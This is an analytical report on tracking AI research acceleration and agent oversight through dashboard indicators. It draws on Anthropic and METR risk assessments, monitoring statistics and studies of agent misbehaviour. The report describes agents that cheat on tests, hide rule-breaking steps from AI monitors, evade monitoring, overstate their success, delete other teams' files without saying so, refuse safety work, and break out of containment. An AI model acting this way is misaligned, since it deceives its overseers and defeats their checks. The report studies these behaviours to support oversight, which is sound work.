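Anthropic's August report covers its models as of 15 July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. In the section on automated research, the company argued that catastrophic risk was low and that it had not reached its threshold. Its evidence included the amount of code Claude wrote and the company's public estimate that AI had sped up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The Next Web adds that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated, so they no longer registered gains in capability. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

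Evaluators have to specify which evidence a summary uses, because two measurements of the same model can suggest different amounts of progress. Model 2 was only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on AECI, Anthropic's general capability index, which suggests a small step. The step looks large on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, for which Mowshowitz gives scores of 62.8% for Model 2, 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. The research test seems more relevant to this threshold, but a single score may not reveal much about the trend, since the older Mythos Preview also outscored Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialised Model 2 for internal work, which would explain why the two measurements differ.

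The private version of the report gave a central estimate just below 2, which left a different impression. According to Brinsa, Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR had seen the private version of the report and extensive other data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

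These two conclusions are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if a company reaches it before the danger becomes severe. The models can therefore be past the threshold while the risk is still low. A summary that gave only the risk rating would not show that the models had passed the threshold.

Cotra went further the next day, saying that from her reading of METR's public report on acceleration and Anthropic's policy, the threshold of dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already. She works at METR, but she did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. By then Anthropic had also changed its position, stating in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

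| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | Well short of doubling the pace |
| 14 August | Anthropic, public report | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| 14 August | Anthropic, private report | Central estimate just below 2 |
| Late September | Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5× |
| Early November | Anthropic, securities filing | "May imminently meet" it |
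| 5 November | METR | Plausible that the July models had crossed it |
| 6 November | Cotra | Appears already crossed |

The September figure comes from Mowshowitz. The entries refer to different times, so they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic could have been slightly below its threshold in mid-July and above it by October, when METR's estimate was about 2.

The remaining disagreement depends on how one reads the policy's baseline and its use of the word "expect". A faster reference period could bring METR's figure below 2. The threshold covers expected as well as observed progress, so Anthropic is close to meeting it if it thinks it may reach the pace imminently. Neither reading is very reassuring. With an estimate this close to the threshold and an uncertainty of tens of per cent, the evidence cannot show which side of it Anthropic is on.

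Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic decided against releasing Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. Keeping a model internal limits misuse by outsiders but does little about the acceleration of AI research, because internal use drives that acceleration.

### The survey behind the February verdict

Anthropic's February report concluded that catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. Much of the case rested on a small survey that asked staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

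If 18 people answer such a survey and all say no, about 15% of the staff could still think the answer is yes, even if the sample was random. With so few answers, one mistake also matters, such as Anthropic counting a missing answer as negative. A larger sample would not have fixed the main problem, which is that the question was about replacing researchers. AI could double the speed of research without being able to replace any of them, and every respondent could truthfully answer no.

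METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the verdict based only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A lack of public reports is useful evidence about a model that many people use, but it would be almost no evidence about Model 2, which only Anthropic's staff can use.

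So a correct verdict can rest on inadequate evidence. The summary's writer can check for this by removing each piece of evidence in turn and asking whether the conclusion still follows. In February it would not have followed without the survey, so the dashboard's line should have read "very low, based mainly on a staff survey with fewer than 20 answers", which would have let readers judge how much weight to give it.

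### Why the reason for a low rating matters

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but also wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating. Senior staff disagreed about the decision. The change therefore reflects greater doubt more than a measured rise in danger, and a chart of the ratings alone would not show that.

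In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on evidence that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

A low risk rating based on limited capability becomes outdated as models improve, whereas one based on tested safeguards could still hold for a stronger model, at least until that model can evade them. This difference is especially important during a takeoff, when capability changes faster than anything else. The dashboard should therefore treat low ratings based on limited capability as temporary and reassess them whenever a company starts using a stronger model internally.

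Developers may also revise a rating later. Anthropic discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological weapons had not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. It then raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low". Dashboard maintainers should keep the original entry and add the correction next to it, so that readers can check how often the first ratings were too optimistic.

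### A template for one line

The template has seven fields: threshold, latest evidence, distance from the threshold, confidence, who judged, date, and models covered. The maintainer copies the threshold from the company's policy, with the date of that version, and then looks for the evidence on which the verdict depends. Distance should be in the threshold's own units. If the threshold is a doubling of the pace and the only evidence is a benchmark score, the entry should be "not measured", because there is no accepted method for converting the score into a change in pace.

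METR concluded in June that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. This is a good example of the wording to use because it specifies the ability, the length of project and the limits of the evidence. The conclusion is about full automation, so it belongs on the dashboard line for a threshold like Google DeepMind's automation level and cannot show whether Anthropic has passed a twofold acceleration.

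"Who judged" should cover the evaluator's name, the evidence it had and the developer's control over publication. METR is an independent organisation, but its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, along with background on earlier models (METR, 2026). METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It worked without pay and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. For the October misalignment review, METR worked from the internal risk report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

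The August report also contains a review by Claude. An instance of Mythos 5 searched Anthropic's internal messages, documents and code for 24 minutes and judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic agreed that the criticism was fair. Such a review can find omissions quickly, but a dashboard should list it as the company's own check, since a Claude model was assessing the risk from Claude models. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of the reports but had not requested one for this report.

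Here is the completed template for the section on automated research, with the company's verdict and METR's side by side:

| Field | Anthropic, August 2026 | METR, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At least 2× the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI (July 2026 wording) | The same |
| Latest evidence | Company estimates of acceleration; clearest evaluations saturated | Private version of the report and other internal data; one indicator implies 1.97× |
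| Distance from threshold | Below 2× in public, just below 2× in private | Close to zero, on either side |
| Confidence | Lower than in earlier assessments | Low on the crossing, which METR calls "plausible" |
| Who judged | Anthropic, without a requested outside review | METR, with extensive access; Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| Date | Published 14 August, as of 15 July | Published 5 November, as of 15 July |
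| Models covered | Models in use by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2 | The same |

The dashboard's front page could summarise this as "Anthropic, research acceleration: about 2× against a threshold of 2×. Company: not crossed. METR: plausibly crossed. Low confidence. Models of 15 July 2026." Averaging the two verdicts would remove the most useful information, that an outside organisation that read the private evidence was less reassured than the company.

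The two dates matter because METR's review appeared 113 days after the cut-off. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in more than seven months. The line should be marked "out of date" as soon as staff begin using a newer model, even if there is no new report. "Models covered" should also separate the models a report discusses from those that were fully tested, because Model 2 had not been through Anthropic's complete set of pre-release tests.

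### What a red, amber or green label would lose

Many dashboards use colours because readers can take them in quickly. In this case, the same evidence could justify green, amber or red. A strict reading of Anthropic's August statement gives green, because the company had not reached its threshold. METR's "plausible" suggests amber, and Cotra's reading suggests red. The choice between green and red may depend on whether the true figure is 1.97 or 2.01, a difference no current method can measure.

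A colour also treats very different positions as equal. Suppose a company's estimate is about as uncertain as METR's, and that METR's range of 1.3 to 3 has an 80% chance of containing the true value. On a logarithmic scale, the chance that the company has really passed a twofold threshold would be roughly:

| Central estimate | Chance that the true figure is above 2× |
|---|---|
| 1.2× | 6% |
| 1.5× | 19% |
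| 1.97× | 48% |

All three estimates are "not yet a factor of 2", so a rule that turned red at 2 would show green for each. For the last one, the chance that the true factor has reached 2 is close to 50%. Anthropic thought its own estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance somewhat but leave it far above 6%.

Adding an amber band from 1.5 to 2 would help show how close a company is to the threshold, but amber would still cover two different situations. One company might have a precise estimate of 1.6 and be confident that it is below the threshold, in which case it needs to watch the trend. Another might need better tests because its current ones have saturated and no longer give a usable measurement.

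The rating for catastrophic risk and the status of the threshold also need separate entries. In November, METR rated the risk "low" and the threshold "plausibly crossed". Combining these into one amber square would overstate the present danger and might give too weak an early warning. If a public dashboard must use colours, it can colour only the threshold's status and print the estimate, range and date beside each colour.

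### Summaries across companies

Each company chooses the question it addresses in its own reports. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a pilot assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR asked the same question about all four companies, which was whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which the agents run autonomously without people's knowledge or permission.

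METR separately assessed what agents could do, whether they would attempt harmful actions and whether safeguards would stop them. The evidence on ability came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about internal use. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

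METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it from a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

That conclusion has most of the parts of a good summary line: a level that agents had plausibly reached, a higher level that they had not, and a warning about how long the finding would hold. Because METR assessed companies rather than single models at release, it also covered internal models that a system card might never mention. But the main findings apply to the four companies together. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, for example, but a reader of the summary cannot tell which company had the weakest. A dashboard should enter the result once, as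 a finding about the group, not in each company's row as if METR had assessed each one separately and reached four verdicts.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, published a trends report in December 2025 that drew on tests of more than 30 models without naming them in the results. Success on its tests of skills needed for self-replication rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. Trends like this can show how fast a dangerous ability is spreading through the field. A dashboard cannot use them to fill in the line for a particular company, because the models are anonymous and the institute did not judge them against company thresholds.

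Comparing companies directly will require shared measurements. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* argued for these and for common rules for reporting incidents. For research acceleration, each developer could report its current pace as a multiple of its 2024 pace, as well as its distance from its own threshold. The year 2024 is convenient because OpenAI's framework already uses it. Developers would also have to use the same capability index, since a company's internal index can favour the skills that company trains for.

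Without a shared measure, ranking companies by how close they are to their own thresholds would favour those with the loosest ones. If two companies had both doubled their pace since 2024, one with a twofold threshold would have reached it, while one with a fivefold threshold would appear to have plenty of room left.

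## Tracking AI agents in safety work and the oversight of agents

A low risk rating based on models' limited capability stops being valid as the models improve. The company then has to rely on safety research and monitoring, and AI agents now do part of both. They search for training methods that make models behave better, review code written by other agents, and monitor other agents for misbehaviour. A dashboard should track how much of this work AI does, because handing it over to AI can narrow or widen the oversight gap.

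### How AI can strengthen or weaken oversight

AI could help safety work keep pace with the rest of AI research, for example by easing the bottleneck in human review at Anthropic. But Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether safety research will speed up as much as the development of dangerous capabilities. If AI tripled the output of capabilities research and raised the output of safety research by half, safety researchers would produce more than before, but their output relative to capabilities research would halve.

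AI widens the gap when its safety work is wrong and nobody notices. Anthropic's definition of sabotage includes altering the results of safety research, whether by accident or in pursuit of dangerous goals. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that a model working as a research assistant could weaken safety guardrails or put subtle bugs into oversight systems.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. It found no confirmed cases, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage, but if agents accept capabilities tasks and turn down some safety tasks, automation will speed up capabilities research more than safety research.

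### Fixing failures that tests can measure

Agents can already do well at one kind of safety research, reducing known alignment failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and had them reduce ten failures in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

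Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it. An AI monitor then checked the code against the rules. If the monitor approved it, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result as:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

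A model that improves from 60% to 80% on a safety test has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction across three to five tests. An agent could not succeed by ignoring a difficult test, because closing 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third gives a mean of zero, while closing half of the gap on all three gives 0.5.

For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

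The comparison favours the agents because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so some of their lead is luck. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly by about five points, the top score would be about 13 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues therefore think the result supports a division of labour in which people choose the tests, agents find promising methods and people refine them. They also found that starting the agents from a researcher's idea did not improve the results, so people may contribute more by defining the problem than by suggesting solutions.

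The agents cheated in about 38 of 1,601 monitored runs (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, and others hid a rule-breaking step from the AI reviewer. The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitoring detected.

In an early trial on a larger model, Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the unfinished version scored close to the released model on the ten failures. They caution that this does not show the model was well aligned overall.

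### Judging which safety research is worth doing

Many safety questions have no test score for an agent to improve. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures whether models can choose the better of two safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which researchers had a strong preference. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

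A score of 60% is about 55 correct choices, while guessing would give 46. The margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the best model may have done little better than chance. The human figure of 83% agreement is also uncertain, since it covers only the 50 pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions, so the labels partly reflect those discussions and may not always identify the better proposal.

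Sarah Wang found in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November 2026) that newer models did worse, with two scoring near chance and one below it. With only 92 pairs, this is weak evidence that models' judgement has declined. It is much stronger evidence that they have not caught up with researchers, because a model that was right 77% of the time would almost never score near 50% on that many pairs.

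Models have a similar weakness in AI research more generally. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals from six models with the papers researchers later published in 2026. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. This makes oversight harder, because a weak proposal takes longer to reject when it reads well.

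A dashboard should have separate lines for carrying out safety research and for judging it. If AI starts to lead the choice of safety projects while its scores on tests like TASTE remain near chance, the company is delegating work that AI does badly.

### Anthropic's figures on oversight and safety compute

In September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of agent oversight and compute use alongside its R&D Automation Index. The table includes details from the Korean summary *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*.

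| Measure | Figure | Definition | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active agents | About 30,000 | Agents running at the same time on the most heavily used internal platform | August 2026 |
| Monitoring coverage | 100% | Share of agents' actions that pass through a monitor | August 2026 |
| Blocked actions | About 1 in 47,000 (0.002%) | Share of actions that the monitoring system stopped | August 2026 |
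| Human review | About 50 a week | Cases that people examined | August 2026 |
| Safety compute | 6% | Safety research's share of the compute used for AI research and development | 13–20 July 2026 |
| Safety compute in AI-led work | 12% | Safety research's share of the compute used for AI-led research and development | 13–20 July 2026 |

Fifty human reviews a week is very few for 30,000 agents. If each agent took one action a minute, together they would take about 43 million actions a day, and the monitors would block about 920 of them. Fifty reviews could then cover fewer than 1% of a week's blocks. Anthropic's agents may be much less active than this, so a dashboard needs the total number of actions as well as the block rate.

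The two compute percentages suggest that AI has taken over more of safety research than of AI research as a whole. Suppose AI leads 20 of every 100 units of research compute. Safety gets 12% of those 20 units, or 2.4, and 6 of all 100 units. AI therefore leads 40% of safety compute, twice its share of all research compute. The ratio is two for any starting figure, provided Anthropic counted both percentages the same way. This may be because people still direct large training runs, which use a lot of compute.

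A single week is too short to show a trend. If research normally uses 100 units a week, including 6 for safety, a training run that adds 50 units would cut safety's share to 4% even if nobody reduced safety research. A dashboard should report both the amount and the share, averaged over three months. It should also include the company's definition of safety research, since training a model to refuse harmful requests could count as either safety work or product development. According to the Korean summary, outsiders could verify Anthropic's compute figures only if the company published these definitions alongside the figures and someone reran the classifier on a random sample.

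### What a fall in blocked actions can mean

At Anthropic's rate, ten million actions would produce about 213 blocks. If every block were justified and monitoring caught half of all bad actions, the agents would have attempted about 426, and half of those would have gone through. If a fifth of the blocks were false alarms, the agents would have attempted about 340.

Now suppose the number of blocks halves the following month while the number of actions stays the same. The table lists three explanations, with false alarms ignored and numbers rounded.

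| Explanation | Bad actions attempted | Share caught | Blocked | Went through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 426 | 50% | 213 | 213 |
| Agents behave better | 213 | 50% | 107 | 107 |
| Detection gets worse | 426 | 25% | 107 | 320 |
| Behaviour and detection both get worse | 852 | 12.5% | 107 | 745 |

A chart of blocked actions would look the same in all three cases, even though seven times as many bad actions get through in the worst case as in the best. Worse detection is a realistic possibility. Outside testers have found weaknesses in companies' monitoring systems, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

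To tell the explanations apart, a company has to measure the monitor's detection rate separately, as oversight red-teaming does. If the monitor catches 100 of 200 planted bad actions, the true detection rate is probably between 43% and 57%, so 213 blocks would imply about 370 to 500 attempts. Real misbehaviour may be harder to spot than the test cases, in which case even the upper figure is too low. According to the Korean summary, outsiders could verify Anthropic's oversight figures only if the company published its detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent teams tested the monitors.

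### Counts of published incidents

A count of incidents depends on what happened, how hard the company looked and what it chose to publish. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most from May or June. A chart of these cases by the date they happened would show fewer after June. OpenAI's agents may have improved, or the company may not yet have found or published the later cases. A dashboard should record when each incident happened, when the company discovered it and when the public learned of it.

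The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for models that had reached the open internet, and notes that companies must report an incident only once they know about it. A company that never searched would have nothing to report and could appear safer than Anthropic. A dashboard should therefore show the size of the search next to the number of incidents.

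*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents, collected from public posts and sorted by an AI classifier. Nobody has verified the reports. The number of sessions they came from is also unknown, so the count could rise simply because more people use agents. The collection is more useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour than for measuring a trend.

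*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) is a better model for a dashboard because the total number of sessions is known. Of 8,600 real coding sessions, about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% a severe case of an agent overstating its success. In some of these sessions, agents added code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Repeating the analysis every three months with the same definitions would show whether such behaviour was becoming more common.

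### Gray Swan's cheating rates

Standardized tests can allow fairer comparisons between models than incident reports. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026, and it includes a test of reward hacking. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant run five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary or reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

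Some of the scores below come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

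The large differences between models are informative, but the smallest may be due to chance. If each model had 250 runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would have cheated in two and GPT-6.2 Sol in about three. Each score is also an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in two of them and never in the rest would score 8%, the same as one that cheated 8% of the time in every scenario. The first pattern might be easy to fix, but the second would make every result from the model slightly doubtful. A dashboard should therefore show the spread across scenarios as well as the average.

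Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so an average for the company would mean little. The most relevant score is for the model that does the company's own research, and that model may not be public. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data but publishes the results, which makes the tracker a useful outside check on companies' claims. However, a low rate in 25 scenarios does not show that an agent behaves well during weeks of safety research.

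### What makes counts comparable

Rates of agent misbehaviour are comparable only if they use the same definition of misbehaviour, the same unit and a similar setting. Two figures about Anthropic are almost identical but measure different things. Live in the Future calculates that Claude models broke out of containment in one of every 47,002 test sessions, based on three incidents in 141,006 sessions. Anthropic's rate is one blocked action in 47,000. The first figure counts real break-ins during hacking tests, and it is measured per session, which can include many actions. If each session had 200 actions, the break-ins would amount to one in 9.4 million actions.

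Audits of the same benchmark can also disagree. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts at a set of cybersecurity tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, had found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Only 41.5% of the attempts that Kouremetis audited were successful, so successful attempts that involved cheating made up about 15% of all attempts. Comparing shares of all attempts cuts the difference from about 120-fold to about 50-fold. The rest could come from different models, different instructions or a more thorough search. NIST describes its figures as detections by its current review tool and warns that it may have missed some cases.

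Instructions alone can considerably change how often agents cheat. When Kouremetis warned the agents that cheating would mean automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four of the 22 models cheated more. A dashboard should therefore record the instructions and keep them fixed between measurements.

Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In automated safety research, Chen and colleagues' agents shared their code and results, so one undetected shortcut could spread through a whole project.

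Incidents among connected agents are not independent. If one agent takes a shortcut and leads 50 others to cheat, a dashboard that counts agents will show 51 incidents, while one that counts outbreaks will show one. Dashboards should report both the number of outbreaks, which indicates how often trouble starts, and the number of agents involved, which indicates how far it spreads.

### Four indicators for agents in safety work

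These indicators cover who does safety work and how well people and monitors oversee it.

| Indicator | Definition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of safety tasks led by AI | Hours of safety work at AL4 or AL5 ÷ hours of all safety work | A rise can be good or bad |
| Share of agent activity monitored | Agent actions that pass through a working monitor ÷ all agent actions | Monitoring an action does not guarantee detection |
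| Share of AI output reviewed by people | AI-produced code changes and results that a person examined ÷ all such output | People can approve work without checking it |
| Serious incidents per million actions | Confirmed serious incidents ÷ agent actions × 1,000,000 | Depends on detection, and the numbers are small |

**Share of safety tasks led by AI.** This metric should use the same automation levels and weighting by hours as the metric for AI's share of all research, so that the dashboard can compare safety work with capabilities work. Code review, monitoring, experiments and project selection each need their own figure, because AI is much better at some of these than at others.

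**Share of agent activity monitored.** Anthropic's entry for August 2026 would be 100%. A drop from 100% can still be a warning, for example if a company starts using a new platform before connecting it to monitoring. The company has to list the systems it counted, or it could report 100% while leaving some agents out. The detection rate should appear on the same line.

The **share of AI output reviewed by people** can overstate how much oversight they provide. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software company Unless, reports results that Anthropic published from a trial with 1,053 paid testers of its coding tool. People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check caught 89%. If the two made unrelated mistakes, using both would catch about 90.5%, only 1.5 percentage points more than the automated check alone. Researchers with time to examine an experiment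 would probably do better than users clicking through permission requests. The indicator should therefore separate quick approvals from detailed reviews, and a company may learn more from examining a small random sample closely than from having people approve everything.

**Serious incidents per million actions.** This rate can change several-fold depending on how "serious" is defined. Reward Hacking in the Wild rates 121 of its reports as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical, and another 618 as significant, meaning recovery took real effort. Including both groups gives about six times as many incidents as including only the severe ones. Anthropic's block rate, about 21 per million actions, does not belong on this line because blocked actions did not go through and may have been harmless.

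Serious incidents should be rare, which makes their rate hard to measure. Even if a company finds none in a million actions, the true rate could be as high as about three per million. If it finds four incidents in ten million actions one quarter and eight in ten million the next, the measured rate has doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 per million. But if the incidents are independent and the true rate hasn't changed, at least eight of the 12 would still fall in the second quarter about one time in five. A company should still fix the cause of each serious incident without waiting for a statistically clear trend.

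## Getting the data and checking it

Most of the indicators depend on records that only AI companies hold. Outsiders can use public sources to estimate only two of the eight shortlisted indicators, and only roughly. These are the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance and the distribution of compute. Dashboard maintainers therefore need a way to get data from the companies and a way to check it.

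### Five routes from a company to a dashboard

Public sources are the only ones that anyone can use without permission. Chan and colleagues suggest that nonprofit research organisations start with researcher headcount, which they can partly get from LinkedIn, and the distribution of compute, which they can estimate from companies' spending. But spending figures are too coarse to separate the compute used to run research agents from the compute used to run experiments.

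Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its figure of 26% for AI-led research, and OpenAI did the same with its figure of 46% for completed tasks. Voluntary disclosure is quick and cheap, but the company chooses the measure, the date and the wording.

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, reads internal records and publishes conclusions. The evaluator can ask follow-up questions and compare records, but the public has to trust the evaluator about anything that stays private.

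Confidential reporting to a government suits data that would help competitors if published. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments build systems for such reporting, and they consider four metrics promising candidates: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and capital's share of research spending.

A government could then publish industry-wide totals, but these protect companies' confidential data poorly when there are only a few companies. Suppose three companies give 20%, 30% and 40% of their compute to internal agents, and a regulator publishes the average of 30%. The company at 20% can work out that its two rivals average 35%. An average can also hide a large change at one company. If one of four companies triples its pace of progress and the others stay as they were, the average pace rises only 1.5-fold. Since a takeoff could start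 at a single company, a regulator should also publish the highest value, perhaps as a broad range and without the company's name.

### How sensitive each metric is

Chan and colleagues rated how sensitive each of their 14 metrics would be for a company to share.

| Sensitivity | Metrics | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Low | AI research evaluations; staff views | Few secrets at stake, though companies may leave out weak results |
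| Low to moderate | Trials against people; oversight red-teaming; misalignment evaluations; compute efficiency; researchers' time | Poor results could harm the company's reputation, and details could expose weaknesses or priorities |
| Moderate | Capital share | Reveals the basic structure of research spending |
| Moderate to high | Oversight retrospectives; subversion incidents; headcount and performance; permission lists | Could expose safety problems, security practices or salaries |
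| High | AI in high-stakes decisions; distribution of compute | Could reveal strategy, total resources and research productivity |

Companies can share many of these indicators more easily if they leave out some detail. A company could publish the percentage of sabotage attempts its checks caught without describing the ones they missed. It could also say that AI systems need approval to change production code, while keeping each team's full permission list private.

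The distribution of compute and the rate of serious defects are the hardest indicators on the shortlist to publish, so companies should report them to a government or an embedded evaluator. Companies could probably publish the other six in summary form. A company may resist publishing the time horizon of an unreleased model more than the "low" rating for research evaluations suggests, because it would show competitors how far ahead the company is.

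A company can collect sensitive data for its own use long before it agrees to share any. To track oversight, Chan and colleagues recommend starting with AI's part in high-stakes decisions, how researchers spend their time, and permission lists. Tracking subversion incidents takes somewhat more effort, and retrospectives on defects take the most. Headcount, compute and capital share are relatively straightforward ways to track how much research AI does. Evaluations and staff surveys are the simplest way to compare progress in automating safety and capabilities research.

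Outside organisations can help by writing the time-tracking software and the survey questions. If several companies use the same survey, no company can word the questions to make itself look better.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, which put the pace of progress at about twice its earlier rate, is a good test of what outside access can achieve. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

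METR called the access to internal data unprecedented. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used in each, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Lorica adds staffing data and employee surveys. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. Only the company can supply these dates, and they matter because staff may use a model in their research for months before the public hears of it.

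According to Brinsa, Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR therefore had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them.

METR alone controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. In return, METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

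Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

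The reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing details that help other companies speed up could raise takeoff risk. But the details are also commercially valuable, so a reader cannot tell which redactions protect the public and which protect Anthropic's lead. An outside referee with access to the full text could tell, but nobody had that role here.

### What a reader can and cannot check

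Readers can check the part of METR's case that depends on benchmark scores. METR published the trend on Anthropic's capability index, and dprkay refit it and got a lower figure. Readers can also see where the private evidence mattered, because METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

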